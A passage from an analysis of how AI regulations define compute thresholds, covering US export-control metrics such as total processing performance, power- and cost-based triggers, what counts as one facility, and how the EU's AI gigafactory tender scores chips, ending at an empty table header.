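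The proposal also changed the conditions on the network and the site. The minimum network speed rose from 100 to 300 Gbit/s (Mayer Brown, 2024). The higher speed alone would have exempted some clusters, but BIS also dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre, which would have brought others in. For example, two campuses with 60,000 H100s each, joined by a fast enough link, would have counted as two clusters below the threshold under the order (in 16-bit arithmetic) but as one cluster above it under the proposed rule. Neither text specifies whether the network speed refers to each chip's connection, each machine's connection or the link between two buildings.

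The rule would have required a company to email BIS each quarter if it was acquiring or developing a cluster above the threshold, conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planning to do either in the next six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would have had to cover plans up to 15 October. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop emailing. The rule would have covered US companies' foreign branches as well as anyone located in the United States.

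BIS planned to ask mostly about matters other than clusters, including how the company protected its training runs, who possessed the finished model's parameters, and what safety tests had found. BIS said it wanted information from companies with "the computing hardware necessary to develop" powerful models, as well as from those already developing them. Cluster speed was a way of finding possible developers early. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and that the new respondents together would spend about 5,000 hours a year answering its questions.

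President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the proposed rule never took effect, so it provides no evidence of how companies would have responded. The most likely way to avoid the rule was to divide a large cluster into smaller ones or connect the machines with a slower network. Either would make training harder, which would deter a company that trains leading models but hardly one that mainly serves users, because copies of a finished model can run on separate groups of machines.

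### Training operations

A threshold set in total FLOP applies to a particular model. According to Heim and Koessler, the AI Act requires the provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the hardware it runs on. A site with only 1,000 H100s could train such a model in about 290 days, but a threshold of 100,000 processors would have to be lowered to 1,000 to include that site.

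Counting this precisely means that the number comes later and from fewer people. A developer's advance estimate can be wrong if the developer extends the run because the model is still improving, or abandons it. The owner of the data centre knows how many hours the chips were in use but may not know whether the customer trained one model or five. After release, other companies often train the model further for their own purposes, and none of them needs to know what the others have done. This is one reason Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run.

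### Electrical power

Electricity demand is often the first of these numbers that anyone outside the company learns. A data centre needs a power supply to open, so the operator has to tell the utility how much power it will need, perhaps before choosing its chips. Outsiders can also estimate a site's power, as Epoch AI does.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order to speed up permits for data centres. The order, published by the White House as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, defines a "Data Center Project" as a facility that needs more than 100 MW of new load for AI inference, training, simulation or synthetic data production. Such projects can receive loans, grants and tax incentives, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). 100 MW is enough for about 67,000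 H100s at the 1.5 kilowatts per chip implied by the Colossus estimate. Because inference counts, a site can qualify even if nobody trains a model there.

Some bills in Congress use a lower number. One from Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer would require AI data centres above 50 MW to report their environmental footprint to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Power is a good unit here because it is closely related to both environmental harm and the cost of expanding the grid. A law that President Trump signed on 3 December 2026 makes operators of AI data centres and cryptocurrency mines pay the transmission costs assigned to them, and requires utilities to obtain financial guarantees before building for them, according to EconoTimes' *Trump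 Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). The law may also improve the data available to other regulators. Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, reported that the Senate's version would require utilities to report their sales to data centres separately.

Power is a much rougher measure of computing. By Epoch AI's figures, 100 MW of computing hardware provides about 124,000 H100-equivalents at Oracle's site in Abilene but only about 79,000 at Amazon's in New Carlisle, which uses different chips. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading machines delivered about a third more computing per watt each year between 2019 and 2025, so the same number of megawatts supports more computing over time.

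A limit in megawatts can also apply to facilities that have nothing to do with AI. The Ratepayer Protection Act, a House bill on who pays for new power plants and lines, originally had wording that could cover any project with a peak demand of 100 MW or more. A committee narrowed it to data centres in July 2026, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *House Panel Narrows Bill To Protect Ratepayers From Data Center Hikes*. The July 2025 order avoids this problem by counting only load for AI, but a utility can't tell from its meter whether that load is AI or video streaming. Somebody has to check what the machines are doing, which removes much of the advantage of using a number that outsiders already have.

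Operators can also divide a project. Under a definition based on new load, a company that adds 90 MW this year and another 90 MW later might never have a project above 100 MW. It could then miss out on a subsidy for larger projects, but it could also avoid a duty imposed on them. *Protecting Communities from Data Center Impacts*, a Senate discussion draft from Sen. Markey's office, includes a way to address such avoidance. It would require certificates for data centres above 50 MW and let the Federal Communications Commission add criteria to the definition, including "anticircumvention provisions".

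### Money

A spending threshold could apply to a company's annual research budget, the price of a data centre or the cost of training one model, and these amounts are very different. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposed trigger is based on a whole firm's spending, whereas New York's law combines the cost of the computing used for a model with a threshold for the number of operations.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* traces how the wording of California's vetoed SB 1047 came to combine a compute threshold with a cost threshold. The bill as introduced covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The version the legislature passed covered such models only if the computing cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

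At Heim and Koessler's prices, the bill would not have covered a run of 10^26 operations. A developer would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million, which is 42 days on the 100,000 H100s instead of 29. The dollar amount was therefore the effective threshold for new models, and it would have exempted larger and larger ones as computing became cheaper. For fine-tuning, the effective threshold was the number of operations, because 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $21 million, well above the required $10 million. Legislators who combine the two units need to do this arithmetic and repeat it when prices change.

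Companies already keep accounts of their costs, but two companies can pay different prices for the same computing. Pilz and colleagues found that their estimates of hardware costs differed significantly from the costs owners reported. They suggest this may be because most of the reported figures come from public projects, which often get larger discounts. A company that trains on its own chips receives no rental bill, so the law has to specify whether to use the market price, a share of the purchase price or only the running costs. It must also specify whether to include researchers' salaries, which are a large and growing part of the cost of developing a model.

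### Capacity and use

Processor counts, cluster speed and grid connections describe a site's capacity, regardless of how its owner uses it. A government wants to measure capacity if it is subsidising data centres or planning power lines. If it is worried about dangerous models, it can use these numbers only to identify sites where someone could train one.

A training total has the opposite limitation. It stays the same whether the developer runs one copy of the finished model or a million. The number of copies matters because an attacker who can run ten thousand can search for weaknesses in far more computer systems than an attacker who can run ten. A company might also download a model whose parameters are public and run it on 100,000 processors without training anything. The AI Act's 10^25 threshold could apply to the model's original developer, but it would not reveal the company's cluster.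 A report on computing clusters would, because, as Heim and Koessler point out, a cluster threshold depends on the "mere possession" of hardware that can train or run models.

Executive Order 14110 used both kinds of unit. A US company had to report if it had either a large enough model or a large enough cluster. The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers' training runs. The provisional test covered a run only if it used more than 10^26 operations and also took place on a cluster that met the speed, network and location conditions. A foreign customer could therefore have avoided being reported by renting 50,000 H100s, which have only half the required speed in 16-bit arithmetic, and training the same model in 58 days instead of 29. The number of operations alone would have been a better test.

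## Defining an advanced processor and a single facility

A rule that counts processors must specify which chips count, and a rule about the size of a facility must specify where one facility ends and the next begins. US export law defines both in unusual detail because BIS has had to revise its definitions repeatedly as Nvidia designed chips to fit just under the limits.

### Total processing performance

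BIS rates each chip by its total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula contains a 2 because this counts as two operations. Manufacturers' data sheets already count this way, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits. If a chip works at several precisions, BIS uses whichever gives the highest TPP, and it ignores speeds that depend on sparsity.

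The fastest version of the H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The chip is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, but each operation has half as many bits, so the TPP is the same. Multiplying by the bit length therefore avoids the ambiguity about precision in Executive Order 14110.

The main limit for a single chip is a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia's A100, its leading chip in 2020, is just above it at 4,992. BIS is more lenient with chips not designed or marketed for data centres, but only if their TPP is below 4,800. The RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has a TPP of about 5,300, so Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

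### Performance density

The first version of the rule, in 2022, required a licence for a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which did AI arithmetic as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data at only 400 GB/s. The slower exchange made training less convenient but did not prevent it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

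The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped this condition and added a test based on the chip's area:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Without a performance density test, a manufacturer could get under a TPP limit by dividing a powerful chip into several smaller ones. Under the 2023 rule, a chip falls into the strictest category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. An H100 has an area of 814 mm² and a performance density of about 19.4. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of about 3,960, which is below 4,800, and a buyer could order four times as many. But the quarter-chip would still need a licence, because TPP and area shrink together and its performance density would stay at about 19.4. A manufacturer would have to cut the H100 into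 ten pieces to get below 1,600, and connecting that many small chips would be much harder.

Only the area made with modern transistors counts, so a manufacturer can't lower a chip's density by adding silicon with older transistors. It can lower the density by leaving some of the modern area unused, as with the H20, which is as large as an H100 but has a TPP of only 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. A second, less strict category covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 is just below the TPP threshold in the first case and the density threshold in the second.

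A threshold for a whole data centre doesn't need a density test. If the owner adds up the TPP of every chip on the site, four chips with a quarter of the TPP each count the same as one chip with the full amount.

### Memory bandwidth

The H20 also showed that limits on TPP and density can miss chips with fast memory. Its memory delivers about 4,000 GB/s, compared with 3,350 for the H100, so it performs very well at inference despite its slow arithmetic. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, and based the requirement on memory and connection speeds.

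The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) introduced controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that manufacturers place beside an AI processor. The limit is 2 GB/s of bandwidth per square millimetre, so it is relative to area, as performance density is.

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse any application to export advanced AI chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed that policy. BIS now decides case by case if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its "total DRAM bandwidth" (DRAM is the chip's main working memory) is below 6,500 GB/s. The rule gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of eligible chips.

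| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Eligible for case-by-case review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |
| Limit | 21,000 | 6,500 | |

The MI325X is less than 1 per cent below the TPP limit. Officials appear to have decided which chips they were willing to let companies sell and then set the limit to allow them. A limit chosen this way is easy to apply to existing products, but it gives little guidance on what level of performance the government considers dangerous.

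The definition of memory bandwidth covers memory inside the chip's package and beside it. Any connection to memory that the manufacturer has not counted among the chip's links to other devices must count towards the memory total, so a designer can't leave memory out of both figures by using an unusual type of connection.

Rather than relying on the data sheet, BIS requires an independent laboratory to test samples from every shipment and confirm the TPP, the memory bandwidth and two other specifications before the chips leave the United States. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee.

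### From chip ratings to quantities

TPP is also useful for limiting quantities because it can be summed across chips, so a mixed order of old and new chips can be measured with a single number. Exporters applying for a licence must state the total TPP of the chips, according to the regulations as CustomsMobile reproduces them.

The most ambitious use of such totals was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Biden administration issued in its last week. It left a group of close allies largely unrestricted and gave most other countries an allocation of 790 million TPP each for 2025 to 2027. That is about 50,000 H100s:

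790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000

Under a separate exemption for small orders, exporters could send any one recipient up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per calendar year (Faegre Drinker, 2025). They had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s) or more, according to JD Supra.

BIS never enforced the framework. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the agency announced that it would rescind the rule, as reported in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The allocations stayed in the published regulations until BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

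The January 2026 rule for China instead limits the total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau to half the total TPP of the same product shipped to US customers since it went on sale there. If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s to American customers, up to 200,000 could go to China. Those chips would have a total TPP of about 3.2 billion, four times what the diffusion framework would have allowed a typical country over three years. Because the limit rises with American sales, it protects the US lead in a particular chip without setting a fixed cap on China's computing power.

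The newest quantity limit concerns computing power that companies use over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A volume above 12 million TPP counts as significant, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

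Twelve million TPP is about 758 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, these chips would take about 386 days to reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. A company that wanted to train a leading model would need far more chips. But BIS says it is also concerned about the running of advanced models, for example in cyber-espionage, and several hundred H100s can run many copies of a finished model.

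### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

TPP totals are exact but hard to picture, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (performance of the chip ÷ performance of an H100)

The result depends on what "performance" means. Nvidia's B300, which reached customers in 2025, shows how much. These are the specifications for the version in Nvidia's GB300 racks:

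| Measure | H100 | B300 | H100s per B300 | B300s needed for 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 989 | 2,500 | 2.5 | 40,000 |
| 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 1,979 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 40,000 |
| TPP | 15,800 | 60,000 | 3.8 | 26,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 3,350 | 8,000 | 2.4 | 42,000 |

TPP gives a much higher figure because of 4-bit arithmetic. A chip is usually about twice as fast when it works with half as many bits, so its TPP stays about the same. But the B300 performs 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, three times its 8-bit speed, so its TPP is 60,000 (15,000 × 4) instead of 40,000 (5,000 × 8). The H100 has no 4-bit circuits, so its TPP gets no such increase.

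A conversion factor of 3.8 is reasonable for a site that serves users, since developers mostly use 4-bit numbers to run finished models, but 2.5 is better for training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. A law that requires 100,000 "H100-equivalents" without further explanation could therefore mean 26,000 chips or 40,000. At, say, $40,000 per chip, the difference is more than half a billion dollars.

In the 64-bit arithmetic used for scientific computing, a B300 is worth only about a fiftieth of an H100, because Nvidia removed most of the chip's 64-bit circuits to make room for others. A research ministry that wanted a machine for both climate models and AI could buy enough B300s to meet a threshold set in H100-equivalents, then find them almost useless for the climate models.

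Even "one H100" needs a definition, because Nvidia sells more than one version. The plug-in card has a TPP of about 12,100, roughly a quarter less than the fastest version. A carefully written rule would avoid the name or specify performance, such as "989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, without sparsity", so that it still makes sense when nobody sells H100s any more.

BIS avoids the conversion by writing its limits directly in TPP, but the limits still aren't neutral between training and inference. The remote-access limit of 12 million TPP equals 200 B300s, but it would equal 300 if BIS counted only 16-bit speed. A GB300 rack contains 72 B300s, so a customer stays under the current limit with two racks and exceeds it with three.

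### Processors that are not GPUs

Some definitions depend on the type of chip. For example, a law could define an advanced AI processor as a GPU or similar accelerator above a certain speed. Under that definition, LineShine, the Chinese machine that leads the TOP500 list, would contain no advanced processors because it uses only CPUs.

LineShine's benchmark results give a rough idea of how much computing power the definition would miss. The machine reached 2.198 exaflop/s, or 2.198 million trillion operations per second, in 64-bit arithmetic. Multiplying 2.198 million by 64, the bit length, gives a TPP of about 141 million, equivalent to about 8,900 H100s. The true TPP must be at least this high, because it is based on the machine's theoretical peak speed, which a benchmark run can't exceed.

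TPP somewhat overstates LineShine's capacity for AI work. It counts a 64-bit operation as four 16-bit ones, although AI models gain almost nothing from the extra digits. The machine's result of 7.92 exaflop/s on the lower-precision test may be a better guide. An H100's 16-bit peak is about 0.001 exaflop/s, so matching that result would take at least 8,000 H100s if LineShine did most of the work in 16-bit arithmetic. LineShine is much smaller than the largest American sites on either calculation, but it has more than ten times the computing power allowed under the remote-access limit.

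The US definition of an advanced chip works better for such machines. It covers any integrated circuit with "digital processing units" that reaches the required TPP and density, whatever its manufacturer calls it, so a CPU with enough circuits for multiplying matrices can qualify.

The minimum TPP for each chip can still lead a regulator to undercount compute when the same definition is used to measure a whole site. A machine with 100,000 CPUs, each with a TPP of 1,500, would have a combined TPP of 150 million, equal to about 9,500 H100s. But its official total would be zero, because each CPU is below the lowest US limit of 1,600. The minimum is sensible for a single export, since one slow chip is not worth a licence application. For a site, it makes more sense to set a much lower minimum or to add up the TPP of every chip that the owner uses for AI.

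A definition with a low minimum could cover a large data centre that mostly hosts websites, because many ordinary server CPUs now include small circuits for AI arithmetic. Asking what the owner uses the chips for avoids that problem, but the use can change from week to week, and an inspector can't determine it by examining the hardware.

### What counts as one facility

Suppose that a company has 60,000 H100s on one campus and 50,000 on another, 40 kilometres away, with a fast link between them. A subsidiary abroad owns 20,000 more, with no such link. The company also rents 30,000 from a cloud provider. Whether it passes a threshold of 100,000 depends on the definition of a facility:

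| What the rule adds up | H100s | Above 100,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Processors on one site | 60,000 | No |
| Processors on sites with a fast link | 110,000 | Yes |
| Processors that the company and its subsidiaries own | 130,000 | Yes |
| Processors that the company and its subsidiaries own or rent | 160,000 | Yes |

The first definition is the easiest to check and suits rules about local effects, such as noise or the load on a power line, but it is too narrow for most other purposes. Even Epoch AI's looser 10-kilometre rule of thumb is better suited to research, where nobody gains by avoiding it, than to a law that imposes an expensive duty, which would give operators a reason to place a building 11 kilometres away.

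### Network speed and training across sites

The network speed that processors need to work on the same task depends on the training method. In the simplest method for two sites, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data. After every step, the sites exchange the parameter changes they have computed, and both apply the average.

For a model with a trillion parameters, each stored as a 16-bit number, one such exchange transfers 16 trillion bits. This takes 160 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits per second. If each step's calculations take 20 seconds, the processors spend most of their time waiting. A link a hundred times faster cuts the wait to 1.6 seconds, and the two sites can work almost like one.

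But the sites can exchange changes less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group of processors trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before sharing its results. With an exchange every 500 steps, the slow link in this example would add only 160 seconds to 10,000 seconds of calculation, or 1.6 per cent. The copies diverge between exchanges, which can make the training less effective, so a developer with a fast network still has good reasons to use it.

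A fixed minimum network speed is hard to defend as the only test of a single facility. Under the 300-gigabit minimum in BIS's proposed reporting rule of 2024, two campuses joined by a slower link would have counted separately even if they were training one model.

The November 2026 rule describes what the network between data centres does rather than how fast it is. Its limit of 12 million TPP applies to a single data centre or to several "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities whose network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This test won't go out of date when networks or training methods improve, but it could combine data centres that have never trained a model together, because cloud companies routinely copy data and move work between sites for reliability. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on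 how the rule combines sites.

### Common ownership

Rules often count all the chips that a corporate group owns, because a company could otherwise avoid a duty by putting half of its chips in a subsidiary. The diffusion framework did this for large cloud companies with a special authorisation to build data centres around the world. Those from allied countries could place no more than 25 per cent of their AI computing power outside the group of allies. According to CustomsMobile, the calculation covered chips owned by the company "and all its subsidiary and parent entities".

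Export rules also classify chips by ownership, so a data centre in Malaysia that belongs to a Chinese company counts as Chinese. There was some doubt about this after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing the diffusion framework, which had restated the licence requirement. BIS settled the matter in guidance issued on 31 May (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement dates from November 2023 and still covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they operate. BIS did not make otherwise compliant data centres switch off chips they already had.

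The test is where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. This usually gives a clear answer, whereas a test based on any foreign shareholding would cover a large share of the world's listed companies. The headquarters test works less well for joint ventures and for investors who have influence without a majority. The November 2026 rule partly addresses this by requiring suppliers to investigate any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control of their customers, although a minority stake alone doesn't make a customer Chinese.

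### Rented capacity

Knowing who owns a data centre is little help in identifying who uses it. The largest sites often carry one company's name but contain another company's chips. At Stargate Abilene, for example, Oracle owns the computing capacity and OpenAI is the customer. A duty on owners would fall on Oracle, but a regulator trying to find out who can train a powerful model needs to know about OpenAI.

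Until November 2026, US export controls had almost nothing to say about renting. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent them in a third country. BIS's press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives closing this route as the purpose of the new rule. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for AI.)

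The rule also applies after the chips are installed, because rented capacity changes much faster than owned capacity. If a data centre provides 500 H100s to a Chinese customer and later adds 300, it passes the limit and needs a licence, even if nobody planned this when the chips arrived. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or posts that people see on shopping sites and social media, so the operator has to know what its customers are running as well as how many chips they use.

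A cloud provider also has to know which customers to add together. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Ten unrelated Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would be well below the limit separately and above it as a group. Counting them as a group would affect many ordinary cloud providers, but counting them separately would require a way to recognise customers with the same parent company, since one company could otherwise stay below the limit by opening ten accounts.

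Finally, a rule on renting has to account for how long the rental lasts. TPP measures speed, so a customer that rents 1,000 H100s has access to 15.8 million TPP whether it rents them for an hour or a year, but it could do very little with them in an hour. To exclude short rentals, a legislator can use the average TPP over a month or switch to the total number of operations. The disadvantage of an average is that a customer could use twice the permitted number of chips for half the month, which is just as good for training a model as using the permitted number all month.

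## How the European Union defined a 100,000-processor facility

In June 2024, Council Regulation (EU) 2024/1732 changed the rules of the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), the body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers. The regulation created a legal category, the "AI-optimised supercomputer", for supercomputers designed primarily to train large general-purpose AI models and to run emerging AI applications. The definition depends only on purpose, so a machine with 500 processors could qualify, while a far larger one designed for weather forecasting would not.

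An AI factory combines such a machine with a data centre and staff who help companies and researchers use it. There are now 19 of them, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The programme did not need a minimum size because officials assessed each proposed machine individually. The Commission's Action Plan of April 2025 then distinguished gigafactories by their size, which it set at more than 100,000 advanced AI processors each.

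### Why the EU wants larger machines

The Council of the European Union gave the official reasons in the recitals (the numbered explanations before the articles of an EU law) of *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), which gave gigafactories a legal basis. The Council expects regions that can develop the most advanced models at scale to lead in innovation and attract the best researchers. It thinks even the best AI factories will mainly be able to develop "middle-range" models.

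That limit exists partly because users share the machines. JUPITER, a German supercomputer, is the most powerful of the AI factories and has about 24,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 per cent utilisation, it could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about four months, but only if its many other users stopped work for that long. A European company that wants to train a leading model therefore usually has to rent processors from an American cloud company.

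Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) links the programme to growing concern about this dependence. Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that the chips will still come from the United States, so gigafactories would reduce dependence on foreign operators but not on foreign chips.

### Parliament's number and the Council's function

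The Commission proposed the gigafactory rules in July 2025. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had the power to decide on them. It had to consult the European Parliament but did not have to follow its advice, and the Council and the Parliament wrote different definitions.

The European Parliament's *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025), adopted on 17 December, defines a gigafactory as a large facility "exceeding 100,000 advanced AI processors", with a reference to the Action Plan. The Council's regulation of 16 January 2026 has almost the same definition but omits the number. It requires "sufficient capacity to handle the complete lifecycle" of very large AI models, from development to large-scale inference. The facility must also include, among other things, storage, fast networks, secure cloud access and a sustainable supply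 of energy and water. The regulation's only indication of size is in a recital, according to which the next generation of leading models is expected to need at least three to four times as many of the most advanced processors as the most powerful AI factories have.

Like other processor counts, Parliament's definition is easy to check but ignores speed, so a site with 50,000 of Nvidia's newest chips would not have qualified. It also does not define "advanced". The number would have been hard to change, because that would have required another amendment to the regulation, and the Council took six months to pass this one.

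The Council's definition will not go out of date when chips improve, but nobody can apply it without deciding what a "very large" model is and how much capacity is "sufficient". The recital helps only a little, because recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but impose no obligations, and "at least three to four times" does not settle whether three is enough. The threshold also depends on the best AI factory at the time, so a new supercomputer in France or Germany could raise it for a gigafactory elsewhere.

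The Council's draft of 28 November 2025 already had a definition without a processor count almost three weeks before Parliament voted, so the Council did not delete Parliament's number. The covering note to that draft, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), lists the main changes to the Commission's proposal but gives no reason for leaving out a processor count. The note describes gigafactories as having "beyond 100,000 advanced AI chips". Perhaps the governments agreed with the number as a description but did not want it in the law.

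The regulation allows a gigafactory to have several sites if at least one of them meets "the scale of an AI gigafactory", but it does not define that scale. EuroHPC JU, which runs the selection, therefore had to set a number.

### The number in the 2026 tender

By June 2026 the minimum for a gigafactory had fallen to 75,000 processors, measured in H100-equivalents. EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), a set of non-binding slides for bidders, describes sites "beyond 75 000". The official call followed on 30 July. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divides the programme into two categories, or lots, to accommodate "different scales of ambition and capacity".

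| | Lot 1 (medium) | Lot 2 (large) |
|---|---|---|
| Gigafactories planned | 4 | 3 |
| First phase, minimum H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Full scale, minimum H100-equivalents | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Full scale, minimum power | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money in the first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money for expansion | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

The full-scale minimums come from the recital. Three to four times JUPITER's 24,000 H100-equivalents is 72,000 to 96,000, which EuroHPC JU evidently rounded up to 75,000 and 100,000. Naming JUPITER as the reference machine for this call also kept the requirement from rising while companies prepared their bids.

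The first-phase minimum for Lot 1 is barely above JUPITER's capacity. Bidders must present a binding plan to reach full scale, but the public money for the expansion depends on the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, which the EU has not yet adopted. Without that money, a site could operate for years as a "gigafactory" with about the computing power of the best AI factory.

The power requirement fits older chips better than newer ones. At the 1.5 kilowatts per chip estimated for Colossus, 100,000 H100s need 150 MW, the minimum for Lot 2. Newer chips need less power for the same computing. At Oracle's site in Abilene, 100,000 H100-equivalents use about 81 MW, not counting cooling. A bidder with the latest chips could therefore meet the computing requirement and still be far below the power requirement. EuroHPC JU accepts a lower power figure if the bidder justifies it.

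### How the tender scores a chip

To convert chips into H100-equivalents, evaluators use a performance score for each type, with the H100 at 1. The tender lists scores for ten other products, and Annex 6 explains how to calculate more. The formula combines arithmetic speed with memory bandwidth, separately for each number precision:

P = 1 ÷ (1/M + 1/C)

M = memory bandwidth × operations per byte ÷ 0.001

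C is the chip's arithmetic speed, and M is the number of operations per second for which its memory could supply the data. The result, P, is always lower than both. If C and M are equal, P is half of either. If one is much lower than the other, P is close to the lower one, so a chip with very fast arithmetic and slow memory has a low P.

The number of operations per byte is 0.125 for 32-bit numbers and doubles each time the number of bits halves, because shorter numbers take up less memory. The last step is to average P over the precisions, using fixed weights, and divide by the H100's average. With Nvidia's advertised speeds, the calculation for the H100 is as follows (speeds in trillions of operations per second):

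| Precision | Weight | M | C | P | Weight × P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 5% | 419 | 67 | 58 | 3 |
| 16-bit | 35% | 838 | 989 | 453 | 159 |
| 8-bit | 37.5% | 1,675 | 1,979 | 907 | 340 |
| 4-bit | 22.5% | 3,350 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | | 502 |

The official total is 501.08, almost the same. The match helps clarify two confusing passages in the annex. One describes the factor of 0.001 as the share of memory bandwidth usable in practice. But the formula divides by this factor, which multiplies the bandwidth by 1,000 instead of reducing it. Dividing makes sense if a chip uses each piece of data about a thousand times before fetching the next, and only dividing gives a total near 501.

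The other passage tells vendors to report the speed a chip can sustain under continuous load, not a brief peak. But the H100's official total matches its advertised peaks, so a vendor of an unlisted chip who followed the instruction would compare that chip's sustained speed with the H100's peak. A chip identical to the H100 that sustained 70 per cent of its peak arithmetic speed would count as about 0.84 of an H100, and a facility would need about 119,000 such chips to reach the equivalent of 100,000.

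The H100 scores zero for 4-bit arithmetic, which accounts for more than a fifth of the total weight, so newer chips have a large advantage, as they do under the US measure, TPP.

Some of the listed scores are also puzzling. Nvidia's B300 scores 3.02 on its own and 4.55 in a GB300 rack, although the formula has no term for the network inside the rack. The rack version's arithmetic is slightly faster, but not 50% faster. With the specifications given earlier for that version, the formula yields about 3.6, even on the generous assumption that the chip handles 8-bit whole numbers as fast as other 8-bit numbers. The annex does not list the data behind the official score, but EuroHPC JU may have given the chip credit for 4-bit whole numbers, since the annex allows credit for some operations that a chip performs only through software.

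The discrepancy matters to bidders because a site would need about 22,000 of these chips to reach 100,000 at a score of 4.55 and about 27,600 at 3.6. At $40,000 per chip, the difference is more than $200 million. EuroHPC JU calls the list of scores "indicative" and the method binding, but it is not obvious which would prevail in a dispute.

### How many chips a gigafactory needs

The table shows roughly how many chips of each type a bidder would need at the official scores. The scores for racks apply to each chip in the rack. (The formula gives the GB200 rack's score of 3.44 from the specifications of a single chip.)

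| Chip | Score | Lot 1, first phase | Lot 2, first phase | Lot 1, full scale | Lot 2, full scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
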